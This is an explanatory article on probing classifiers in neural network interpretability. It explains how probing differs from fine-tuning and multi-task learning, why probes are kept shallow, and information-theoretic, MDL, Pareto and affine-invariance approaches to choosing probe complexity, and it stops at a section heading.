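# Probing, Fine-Tuning and Multi-Task Learning: Why Probes Leave the Model Unchanged and Are Kept Shallow

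## What a probe is, and how it differs from fine-tuning and multi-task learning

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, while the network's parameters stay fixed. Researchers use probes to find out what information a trained network carries at a given point in its processing, such as whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs or true statements from false ones. Fine-tuning and multi-task learning also attach a classifier to a network and train it on labelled examples, but this training also changes the network, so the same score can mean different things depending on which procedure produced it.

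*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Other groups soon did the same with translation systems and sentence encoders, and Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the idea to computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the most productive years of this work between 2016 and 2019. Neuroscientists use a closely related method, multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which a linear classifier decodes information from an fMRI scan. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the two methods as essentially equivalent, though probing has much better data, because researchers can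 read every activation of an artificial network exactly, while a scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time.

### Layers, representations and gradients

A neural network consists of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

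A network's parameters are its weights and biases. Its representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations that the layer produces for that input. A trained network's parameters are the same for every input, while its representations change with the input. A probe takes these representations as its data. The network that produces them is the probed model, and the part of it up to the layer being probed is often called the encoder.

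Training requires a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the correct labels. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss contains one derivative for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the output and working backwards, multiplying derivatives layer by layer. The gradient therefore reaches every layer below the output unless it is blocked.

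A parameter is frozen if training does not update it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language model whose word embeddings come from an earlier training run and stay constant while training adjusts the layers above them.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class, adds a bias, and picks the class with the highest total. With two classes, its decision boundary is a straight line if there are two inputs and a flat surface of higher dimension if there are more. Two classes are linearly separable if some such boundary puts every example on the correct side. A linear probe is a linear classifier whose input is a representation. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers of nonlinear units between the representation and the output, so its boundary can bend. A probe's capacity is the range of input-output rules it can learn.

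In a typical case described by Keller and Eisenmann, Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, collected the activations at intermediate layers, and trained a linear classifier to predict which statements were true. With some preprocessing of the activations, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on test statements at layer 12. Truth is therefore decodable from layer 12, meaning that a specified kind of probe can predict it on data the probe did not see in training. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) calls much the same quantity "recoverability". For the model to be using this information, changing the encoding of truth at layer 12 would have to change the model's output in the expected way, which the 94% accuracy does not measure.

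### The three objectives

The procedures differ most clearly in what each one minimises. Let h(x; θ) be the representation that an encoder with parameters θ gives to an input x, and let θ₀ be the value of θ after the model's original training. A classifier g with parameters φ predicts a label z from the representation. L is the loss on one example, and Σ denotes the sum over the labelled examples.

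Probing: minimise over φ alone

Σ L( g(h(x; θ₀); φ), z )

Fine-tuning: minimise over φ and θ together, starting from θ = θ₀

Σ L( g(h(x; θ); φ), z )

Multi-task learning: minimise over θ, φ₁ and φ₂ together

Σ L₁( g₁(h(x; θ); φ₁), y ) + λ Σ L₂( g₂(h(x; θ); φ₂), z )

In the last line, y is the label of the main task, z is the label of the added task, and λ is a weight that sets how strongly errors on the added task affect the shared parameters θ. Each task has its own classifier on top of the shared network, called a head in fine-tuning and multi-task learning. A head and a linear probe can be the same piece of code, but training a head can also change θ, whereas training a probe cannot.

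| Procedure | What the classifier can read | What training changes | What question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | The representation that the model already produces | The probe only | Can this kind of classifier predict the property from this representation? |
| Fine-tuning | Whatever representation training can reach from θ₀ | The head and some or all of the model | How well can this model do the task once it has adapted to it? |
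| Multi-task learning | A representation that forms under both losses | The shared parameters and every head | How well can one network do both tasks, and does either help or harm the other? |

Some consequences follow from the formulas alone. Probing is fine-tuning with θ held at θ₀, so with the same classifier on top, the lowest training loss available to fine-tuning can never be higher than the lowest available to probing. A better fit after fine-tuning is what anyone should expect, and it is no evidence that the property was already there in the original representation. (Scores on held-out data carry no such guarantee.)

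Under probing, h(x; θ₀) is constant for each input, so a researcher can compute it once and store it. Alain and Bengio did this with an image classifier and could process about 6,000 stored examples per second, compared with about 100 when they ran the model each time. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this for the layers it updates, because every training step makes the stored vectors out of date.

Because a probe depends on the model's fixed parameters θ, its results are specific to those parameters. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained on one checkpoint, a saved state of a model during training, works less well on another, since the two may encode the same features along different directions.

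A paper may also call a probe "frozen" when part of the model is still being trained. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a "frozen linear probe" on a question-answering task about semantic roles, or who did what to whom. In the probe condition, the transformer blocks that make up the body of the model stay frozen, but training still updates the token embeddings, the vectors through which text enters the model. Gradients pass down through the frozen blocks to the embeddings, and every layer then produces new representations for the same sentence. Strictly speaking, this is partial fine-tuning, so the gap between the two conditions measures what changing the blocks adds once the embeddings can already adapt. The same paper also trains probes in the full sense, at individual layers with the embeddings unchanged.

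### Keeping the gradient out of the model

Alain and Bengio worked with networks that sort images into classes. At each layer k, they fitted a classifier, softmax(W h_k + b), to predict the image's class from the layer's representation h_k. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training changes only the probe's weights W and biases b. They compare the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. A thermometer has working parts of its own, and it is useful as long as it does not change the temperature it is measuring.

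Probes can be trained while the model itself is still training, as long as the probe's loss never updates the model. Alain and Bengio give two ways to ensure this. One is the stop_gradient operation in the programming library TensorFlow, which passes the representation to the probe unchanged but sends no gradient back to the model. The other is to manage the probe's parameters separately from the model's. In diagrams, they mark the connection from model to probe with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that lets current flow in only one direction.

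Blocking the gradient from the added head to the shared parameters makes the head a probe, because it still trains on its own label but doesn't change those parameters. Setting λ to zero in the multi-task objective is different because it also stops the head from training.

In one of their experiments, they built a deliberately bad 128-layer network to classify handwritten digits, with a connection that carried the input straight past the first half. The network trained successfully and its loss showed no sign of trouble, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half, even though its weights were not zero. If the probes' gradients had flowed into those layers, they would have pushed the layers towards predicting the digits, and the probes might well have missed the fault.

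Alain and Bengio make the same distinction when they discuss future work. They imagine training a model so that certain layers become useless to linear classifiers, and remark that such probes would no longer be "non-invasive", because they would feed a signal back to the model. Some networks have intermediate classifiers designed to feed back such a signal. For example, the image classifier Inception v3 has an auxiliary head that contributes to its training.

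### Why their probes are linear

Alain and Bengio have two main reasons for using linear classifiers, and neither is the later, more usual concern that a probe might memorise or learn the task itself.

The first reason to keep a probe linear is that the fit is convex. For a fixed set of representations, any local minimum of a linear classifier's cross-entropy loss is also a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a bad solution. The result at a layer then reflects the representation rather than chance in the optimisation. Adding a hidden layer to the probe makes the fit non-convex. When colleagues suggested multi-layer probes, Alain and Bengio answered that the idea might be worth pursuing in a particular setting but was premature.

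But convexity only helps with the training loss. A linear probe can still overfit if it has enough inputs. The early layers of Inception v3 output a few million numbers per image, enough to make a single probe several gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore reduced the number of features before fitting, by random selection in some experiments and pooling in others.

Their other reason is that the classifier's last layer is linear, so training strongly pushes the final representation to make the classes linearly separable. A linear probe at an earlier layer measures how close the representation already is to the form the last layer needs. This argument is strongest for the labels the model was trained on. It is weaker for other properties at intermediate layers, whose outputs feed further nonlinear layers, which is partly why researchers later disagreed about how complex a probe may be.

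Linear separability is also different from the amount of information in a representation. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. If probes measured information, their error could only stay level or rise with depth. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same lion. The dump contains at least as much information, but nobody could recognise the lion from it quickly. Deeper layers make information easier for a linear classifier to use, and a linear probe measures how well such a classifier can use it.

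Their clearest result comes from ResNet-50, a network of sixteen successive blocks that each add a correction to their input. They took a version already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted a probe at the input and after every block. The share of validation images that the probes got wrong fell almost steadily:

| Where the probe reads | Channels | Probe error |
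|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 4 | 512 | 0.87 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The table is evidence that the deeper probes' lower error is not mainly due to their having more inputs. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of the image down to a single number, so the probe at the last block had 2,048 inputs, while the one at the start had only three if they treated the input in the same way. Between blocks 8 and 13, however, the number of channels is constant and the error still falls from 0.77 to 0.51. Where the channels double from 512 to 1,024, the error does not fall at all. The figures for the early layers deserve some caution, because pooling discards where things are in the picture, and an early layer may hold much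 of its information in that arrangement.

ResNet-50 was trained with a loss on its final output only, so this gradual improvement in separability through the middle of the network is a by-product of training. The probes cannot have caused it because they did not change the network.

### An example with two bits

A small example shows the effect of the choice of procedure. The input is two bits, a and b. The encoder is a layer of two ReLU units whose weights copy the bits, so its representation is (a, b). The label to predict is whether exactly one bit is 1, a function known as exclusive or (XOR).

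A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and answers yes when the score is above zero. To classify all four inputs correctly, it must give (0,1) and (1,0) positive scores, so w₂ + c and w₁ + c must both be positive, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. It must also give (0,0) and (1,1) scores of zero or below, so c and w₁ + w₂ + c must both be zero or below, and so must their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c. No values of w₁, w₂ and c satisfy both conditions, so a linear probe can get at most 3 of the 4 inputs right. The score a + b − 0.5 does this, getting only (1,1) wrong.

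An MLP probe with two hidden units classifies all four cases correctly. The units compute u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the probe outputs u − 2v. Jurafsky and Martin use the same pair of units to show why networks need hidden layers.

| Input (a, b) | u | v | u − 2v | Exactly one bit is 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
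| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

The encoder was the same for both probes and contained everything needed to work out the answer, but the linear probe still failed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that such a failure shows only that a linear probe cannot recover the structure well, not that the structure is absent. The MLP probe's success is just as hard to interpret, because the encoder only copied its input and the probe computed XOR itself. Potts discusses this difficulty in his Stanford lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, under the heading "Probing or learning a new model?" A probe is hard to distinguish from an ordinary supervised model that takes its features from a network, and at least some of what it finds is likely to be in its own parameters.

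Today, probes are usually kept shallow because a large one could solve the task by itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) attributes the popularity of linear probes to their simplicity, which makes them unlikely to be mistaken for such a network. A shallow probe need not be linear, however. The paper treats the linear probe as the first in a family of polynomial probes. The next in the family, a quadratic probe, can detect when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, because a + b − 2ab equals 1 only in that case.

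If we now fine-tune the encoder on the same label, with a linear head on top, training can turn the encoder's two units into u and v. The representation of each input becomes (u, v), the linear head computes u − 2v, and the network gets all 4 cases right. This is exactly the computation that the MLP probe carried out. The only difference is that the hidden units now lie below the point where the representation is read, so a linear classifier suffices. The tuned encoder represents XOR linearly, and someone who saw only the tuned network might wrongly conclude that the original encoder did too.

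The tuned encoder has also lost information about bit a. It maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same vector, (1, 0), although bit a is 0 in the first input and 1 in the second. No classifier can give different answers to identical vectors, so a probe for bit a on the tuned encoder gets at most 3 of the 4 inputs right. A linear probe on the original encoder would get all 4. The MLP probe caused no such loss because its hidden units were separate from the encoder, whose representation was still (a, b).

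Multi-task learning can preserve bit a. If the encoder has a third unit and is trained jointly on both labels, "exactly one bit is 1" and "a is 1", it can keep u and v for the first label and copy a into the third unit. Two linear heads can then predict both labels correctly. A third unit is the simplest arrangement, but two units are enough. If the first unit computes ReLU(2a + b) instead of u, it takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Bit a is 1 exactly when that value is above 1.5, and subtracting 3v gives 0, 1, 2 and 0, which is above 0.5 exactly when one bit is 1. So the fine-tuned encoder had room for bit a, but it discarded the bit because its only training loss did not penalize doing so.

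## The theoretical argument over how complex a probe may be

The usual argument for shallow probes is that a large probe may solve the task by itself, as the MLP probe did with exclusive or. Lee and Kondor describe the extreme case, a universal approximator, which is a family of functions that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Success with such a probe may reveal very little about the representation, whereas a linear probe can succeed only if the classes are already close to linearly separable.

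Shallow probes also suit a researcher who wants to know what information the layers after the probed one can use. Those layers can do only limited computation, so they may be unable to use a property that only a very large probe can recover. For this purpose, a probe about as powerful as one of those layers is a better guide than the most powerful probe available.

### The best probe gives the tightest bound

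Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject limits on probe complexity. They argue that if probing is meant to measure how much a representation reveals about a label, it should estimate the mutual information between the two, using the probe that predicts best, however large it is.

Let T be the label and R the representation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation. A yes-or-no label with both answers equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known. Mutual information is the difference:

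I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p(t | r) of each label given each representation. A probe supplies an estimate q(t | r) of that probability. Its cross-entropy H_q(T | R) is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over labelled examples, the same loss that trains the probe, measured here in bits. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p plus log₂(p/q), averaging over the true distribution splits the cross-entropy in two:

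H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average of KL( p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The cross-entropy is therefore never smaller than the conditional entropy, and it follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A balanced yes-or-no label has 1 bit of entropy, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits shows that the representation holds at least 0.4 bits of information about the label. If a bigger probe on the same representation reaches 0.1 bits, the representation holds at least 0.9. Both bounds are correct, but the bigger probe's is closer to the real value. The inequality doesn't depend on the probe's size, so there is no reason to prefer the weaker bound.

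The cross-entropy in this bound is an average over the true distribution, so a researcher has to estimate it on held-out data. A probe that has memorised its training set can have a training loss near zero without showing that the representation carries any information about the label. The bound also depends on the probabilities the probe assigns, so two probes with the same accuracy can give different bounds. If a probe is right 95% of the time on the balanced label and always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, its cross-entropy is 0.29 bits and the bound is 0.71 bits. If it is equally accurate but gives every answer a probability of 0.999, its confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy to 0.50 bits and the bound drops to 0.50 bits.

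In 2019, Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict new labels from a representation only to the extent that the representation carries information about them. Learning the task is therefore the same as finding the information. This is plainly correct for the two copied bits, which contain all the information about their exclusive or, as an MLP probe's low cross-entropy proves.

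### Why information cannot rank representations

The trouble is that almost everything computed from a sentence contains that information. By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about a label than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues show that, under one assumption, it cannot hold less either. They work with BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector depending on the whole sentence, and they assume that no two words in any two sentences ever get exactly the same vector. BERT then has an inverse, a function that recovers the sentence S from its vectors. Applying the data processing inequality once to BERT and once to its inverse gives

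I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last quantities are identical, so the one in the middle must equal them.

Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences, but the space of vectors is continuous, so the probability that two sentences would get exactly the same vector is zero even if the vectors were drawn at random. (They set aside the finite precision of computer arithmetic.) A network can still break the assumption. The fine-tuned encoder in the two-bit example gave (0,1) and (1,0) the same vector, and with all four inputs equally likely, this cut the information about bit a from 1 bit to 0.5. But that encoder had only two units, each of which outputs exactly zero across half its input range. Exact collisions between the long vectors of a language model are much less likely.

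Where the assumption holds, mutual information cannot rank layers, because every layer that keeps its inputs distinct contains as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. It also cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, because the proof does not depend on training and random weights will usually keep inputs distinct too. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines a property such as a word's part of speech. That is a fact about the language, as Pimentel and colleagues accept, and it would be the same for every model probed.

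Their own measurements support this in an odd way. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The gain is how many fewer bits of uncertainty about the tags remain with BERT's vectors than with fastText's.

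| Language | Training words | Entropy of the tags (bits) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The true gain can never be negative, because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is and therefore its fastText vector. Yet the estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. So even with large, carefully chosen probes, the experiment partly measured how hard the information was to extract. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words,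 a task that depends more on context, the estimated gain was positive in every language, but no more than about 12% of the label's entropy.

They conclude that probing should aim at ease of extraction, and credit Saphra and Lopez with an early version of the idea, that simple probes may reveal whether later components can readily use the information. They do not define ease of extraction, but warn against equating it with the number of layers in a probe. A single hidden layer with enough units can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs, so probes with one hidden layer can vary greatly in size.

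Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe gives a poor estimate of information. But a researcher who wants to compare layers or models must limit the probe, because otherwise the correct answer is always that they contain the same amount of information.

### Information relative to a class of probes

The one possible definition of ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues mention comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It keeps the form of mutual information but limits the observer to a chosen set of predictive models, V. For an input X and a label Y,

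H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

H_V(Y) = the same, for models that receive an empty input ∅

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the model f gives to label y after seeing x. The lowest value is strictly an infimum, which models in V may approach without reaching. The result, called V-information or usable information, is the number of bits that the input saves an observer who can use only models in V. Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the input, so if a model in V makes some prediction for one x, V must also contain a model that makes that prediction for every x. Linear probes satisfy this because setting the weights to zero leaves only the bias. The requirement ensures that usable information is never negative and is zero when the input and label are independent.

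If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate. If V contains only linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise and the target is a number, I_V is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. The two sides of the argument over probe size therefore want to estimate I_V with different choices of V.

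Processing data can increase its usable information, which violates the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues consider this a virtue. Their example is a message encrypted with a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for an ordinary language-processing model until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that these facts are consistent because processing adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

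In the two-bit example, suppose the four inputs are equally likely, so that the label "exactly one bit is 1" has 1 bit of entropy. Let V be the set of logistic probes, which are linear probes that turn their score s = w₁a + w₂b + c into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). As before, the two yes scores and the two no scores have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so both pairs have the same mean, m. The loss is a convex function of the score, so the average loss is at least log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) on the yes inputs and at least log₂(1 + eᵐ) on the no inputs. The mean of these two bounds is smallest at m = 0, where both equal 1 bit. No logistic probe can therefore have an average loss below 1 bit, and a probe that ignores its input can achieve 1 bit. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

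A linear probe can still get three of the four inputs right, but accuracy and usable information measure different things. The score a + b − 0.5 reaches that 75% accuracy but gives (1,1) a fairly high probability of the wrong answer, and the probe's cross-entropy is 1.13 bits, worse than always answering 50:50.

For MLP probes with two hidden units, the usable information is 1 bit. The function u − 2v equals 1 for the yes inputs and 0 for the no inputs, so the score 10(u − 2v − 0.5) is 5 or −5 and the cross-entropy is about 0.01 bits. Multipliers larger than 10 can bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. Once fine-tuning has moved u and v into the encoder, the information usable by a logistic probe rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

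*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that estimating the measure requires training only two models, one with the input and one without. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version for single examples, which can be negative when the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of the estimate. With N examples, and log-probabilities between −B and B, the estimate is within

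4ℜ + 2B √( 2 log(1/δ) / N )

of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The term ℜ, the Rademacher complexity of the probe family, measures how well the family can fit pure noise on N examples. It grows with the flexibility of the family and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. So there is a statistical reason for a modest probe as well: with a fixed amount of data, information relative to a small family is easier to estimate reliably.

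The definition of V-information leaves the choice of V open, so a claim like "layer 12 holds 0.8 bits about truth" is incomplete without a qualifier such as "for logistic probes". It also treats every model in V as equally easy to learn, whether that takes a hundred examples or a million.

### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. In their setup, Alice has n representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a probe, each label would take −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives it, so the total would be the probe's cross-entropy summed over the data. Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to get it to him count too. The total is the description length of the labels,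 and a shorter one means that the representation makes the labels easier to predict.

Their online code avoids sending the probe by letting Bob train it. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training method, and divide the data into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, and so on up to t_S = n. With K possible labels, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ( labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations ), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

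- t₁ log₂ K is the cost of the first block. No probe exists yet, so every label costs log₂ K bits, the price of picking one of K equally likely options.
- θᵢ stands for the parameters of a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Bob has already received those labels, so he can train exactly the same probe as Alice.
- p_θᵢ(…) is the probability that this probe gives to the correct labels of the next block, which it has not yet seen. Minus its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits Alice needs to send them.
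- The sum covers the remaining S − 1 blocks, with a new probe trained on more data each time.

In their experiments the first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent.

Suppose 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels are split into blocks ending at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. On one representation, successive probes need 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label for the later blocks, so the total is 100 + 30 + 40 + 60 = 230 bits. On another, they need 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, so the total is 100 + 90 + 120 + 60 = 370 bits. The last probe is equally good on both representations, so an ordinary comparison of the final probes would show a tie. The code is longer for the second representation because the probe needed more examples to reach that performance.

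Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which directly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Its length is the cross-entropy plus KL(β ‖ α), where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance and β is the distribution Alice has after training. Weights that can be imprecise without harming the predictions take few bits to send. The method also removes units that don't improve the predictions enough to justify the bits they add, so training determines the size of the final probe and the researcher doesn't have to choose it.

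They tried both codes on ELMo, an older language model with an embedding layer (layer 0) and two layers above it that take context into account. The probe, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, was trained to predict real part-of-speech tags and, in a separate control task, tags drawn at random for each word type and kept the same wherever that word appeared.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
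|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The embeddings at this layer depend only on the word, and so do the random tags. Yet the code for the random tags was much longer, because the probe had to learn them one word at a time. The variational code also showed that the random tags needed a larger probe. Training reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Code length also ranked layers 1 and 2 in the same order across five random seeds, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

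Description length can also distinguish models that would probably score the same on mutual information. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones, accuracy on a similar tagging task fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% at layer 1, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Voita and Titov argue that their method removes the need to search for the right probe settings, and their tests support a limited form of this claim. In all ten settings they tested, codelength correctly ranked the real tags at layer 0 as easier than the random ones, while accuracy gave the wrong order in eight. But all ten probes were MLPs with one or two hidden layers, 50 to 1,000 units wide. The choice of probe family still matters outside that range. On the two copied bits, a logistic probe could not compress exclusive or with any amount of data, while an MLP probe would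 compress it well after a few examples.

The codelength also depends on the size of the dataset, so two codelengths are comparable only if they come from the same amount of data. When the dataset is very large, even the probes trained on early blocks perform nearly as well as any probe in their family can, and the codelength per label approaches the conditional V-entropy of Xu and colleagues. Codelength therefore differs most from usable information when labels are scarce.

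### Accuracy at every level of complexity

A researcher can also report results for probes at many levels of complexity instead of choosing one. Pimentel, Saphra, Williams and Cotterell proposed this in *Pareto Probing* (2020). A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and at least as accurate, or more accurate and no more complex. Plotting the accuracy of a representation's optimal probes against their complexity gives a curve, and one representation is clearly better than another for a task if its curve is higher everywhere.

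Such curves can show whether a poor linear result means that a property is missing or only that it is hard to extract, as the two-bit encoders illustrate. Complexity here is the degree of a polynomial probe, and a degree-0 probe always gives the same answer. For "exactly one bit is 1", the copied bits allow accuracies of 50%, 75% and 100% at degrees 0, 1 and 2, while the fine-tuned encoder allows 50% at degree 0 and 100% from degree 1 onwards. Comparing only quadratic probes would show no difference, and comparing only linear probes would not show that the copied bits contain the whole answer. For bit a, the copied bits allow 100% at degree 1, while the fine-tuned encoder allows no more than 75% at any degree, because it has lost information needed to recover a.

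In real data the curves may cross, and then which representation is better depends on how much complexity the researcher allows. There is also no neutral measure of complexity for the horizontal axis. Degree, number of hidden units, size of the weights and ability to memorise random labels are all reasonable measures, and they may rank probes differently.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

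Lee and Kondor try to derive the set of permitted probes from a principle. They begin with two language models, A and B, that give the same score to every output on every input. Any property of A's behaviour is also a property of B's, so a good probe for A should have a counterpart for B, even though the two models may have entirely different weights.

At the final layer the possible differences turn out to be small. Let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be the final representations, both with d dimensions, and let W_A and W_B be the matrices that turn them into output scores. Since the scores agree,

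W_B h_B(x) = W_A h_A(x) for every input x

Lee and Kondor assume that the representations of the various inputs span all d dimensions, and that each matrix has rank d, so that no direction is invisible in the output. It is then possible to pick d outputs whose rows in W_A are linearly independent, and the corresponding rows in W_B must be independent too. These rows form two invertible square matrices, M_A and M_B, with M_B h_B(x) = M_A h_A(x). Multiplying by the inverse of M_B gives

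h_B(x) = M_B⁻¹ M_A h_A(x)

So B's representation is A's after an invertible linear transformation G, which is the same for every input. If the output layer has biases, the representations can also differ by a constant shift b, because changes in the biases can cancel it. The general relation is therefore the affine map h_B(x) = G h_A(x) + b. The result also holds when only the output probabilities agree, and it holds approximately when the scores nearly agree, though the error can be large if the output layer barely responds to some directions.

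The models' behaviour gives no reason to prefer A's coordinates to B's. Lee and Kondor therefore require a family of probes to be stable under affine maps, meaning that if a probe is in the family, the probe that gives the same scores after the coordinates change must be in it too. Linear probes meet this requirement because a weighted sum of the transformed activations is also a weighted sum of the original ones, plus a constant. Probes that each read one neuron do not, because a property stored in one neuron of A may be spread over hundreds in B.

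Polynomials that use only a few terms fail too, because a change of coordinates can turn one term into several. For example, replacing x₁ with x₁ + x₂ turns x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². Lee and Kondor tested this on a synthetic regression task with 64 dimensions. After random affine changes of coordinates, a full quadratic probe, rewritten for the new coordinates without retraining, reproduced its old scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe confined to the 50 terms that mattered most in the old coordinates did far worse than predicting the average.

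Stability alone is too weak a restriction, since the set of all continuous functions is stable. So they also require shallowness, which means that the probes' scoring functions must form a finite-dimensional linear space. Such a space consists of all the weighted sums of some fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that any family that is both stable and shallow, apart from the one containing only zero, consists of exactly the polynomials up to some degree.

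With a single input x, the main steps are short:

1. The family contains every shifted copy f(x + a) of a function f. It therefore also contains the differences (f(x + a) − f(x))/a, and, because a finite-dimensional space contains its own limits, the derivative of f.
2. In a finite-dimensional space, repeated differentiation must eventually give a combination of earlier derivatives. Functions with this property are sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, where sines and cosines count as exponentials with complex exponents.
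3. The family must also contain every rescaled copy. If it contained eˣ, it would contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, none of which is a combination of the others. These would need infinitely many dimensions, so only polynomials remain.

With several inputs, mixing the coordinates of one polynomial of the highest degree produces every term of that degree, much as x₁² produced x₁x₂ and x₂² above. Differentiating those terms produces all the lower-degree terms. A highest degree of 1 gives the linear probes, with their biases, and a highest degree of 2 gives the quadratic probes.

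### When a quadratic probe helps

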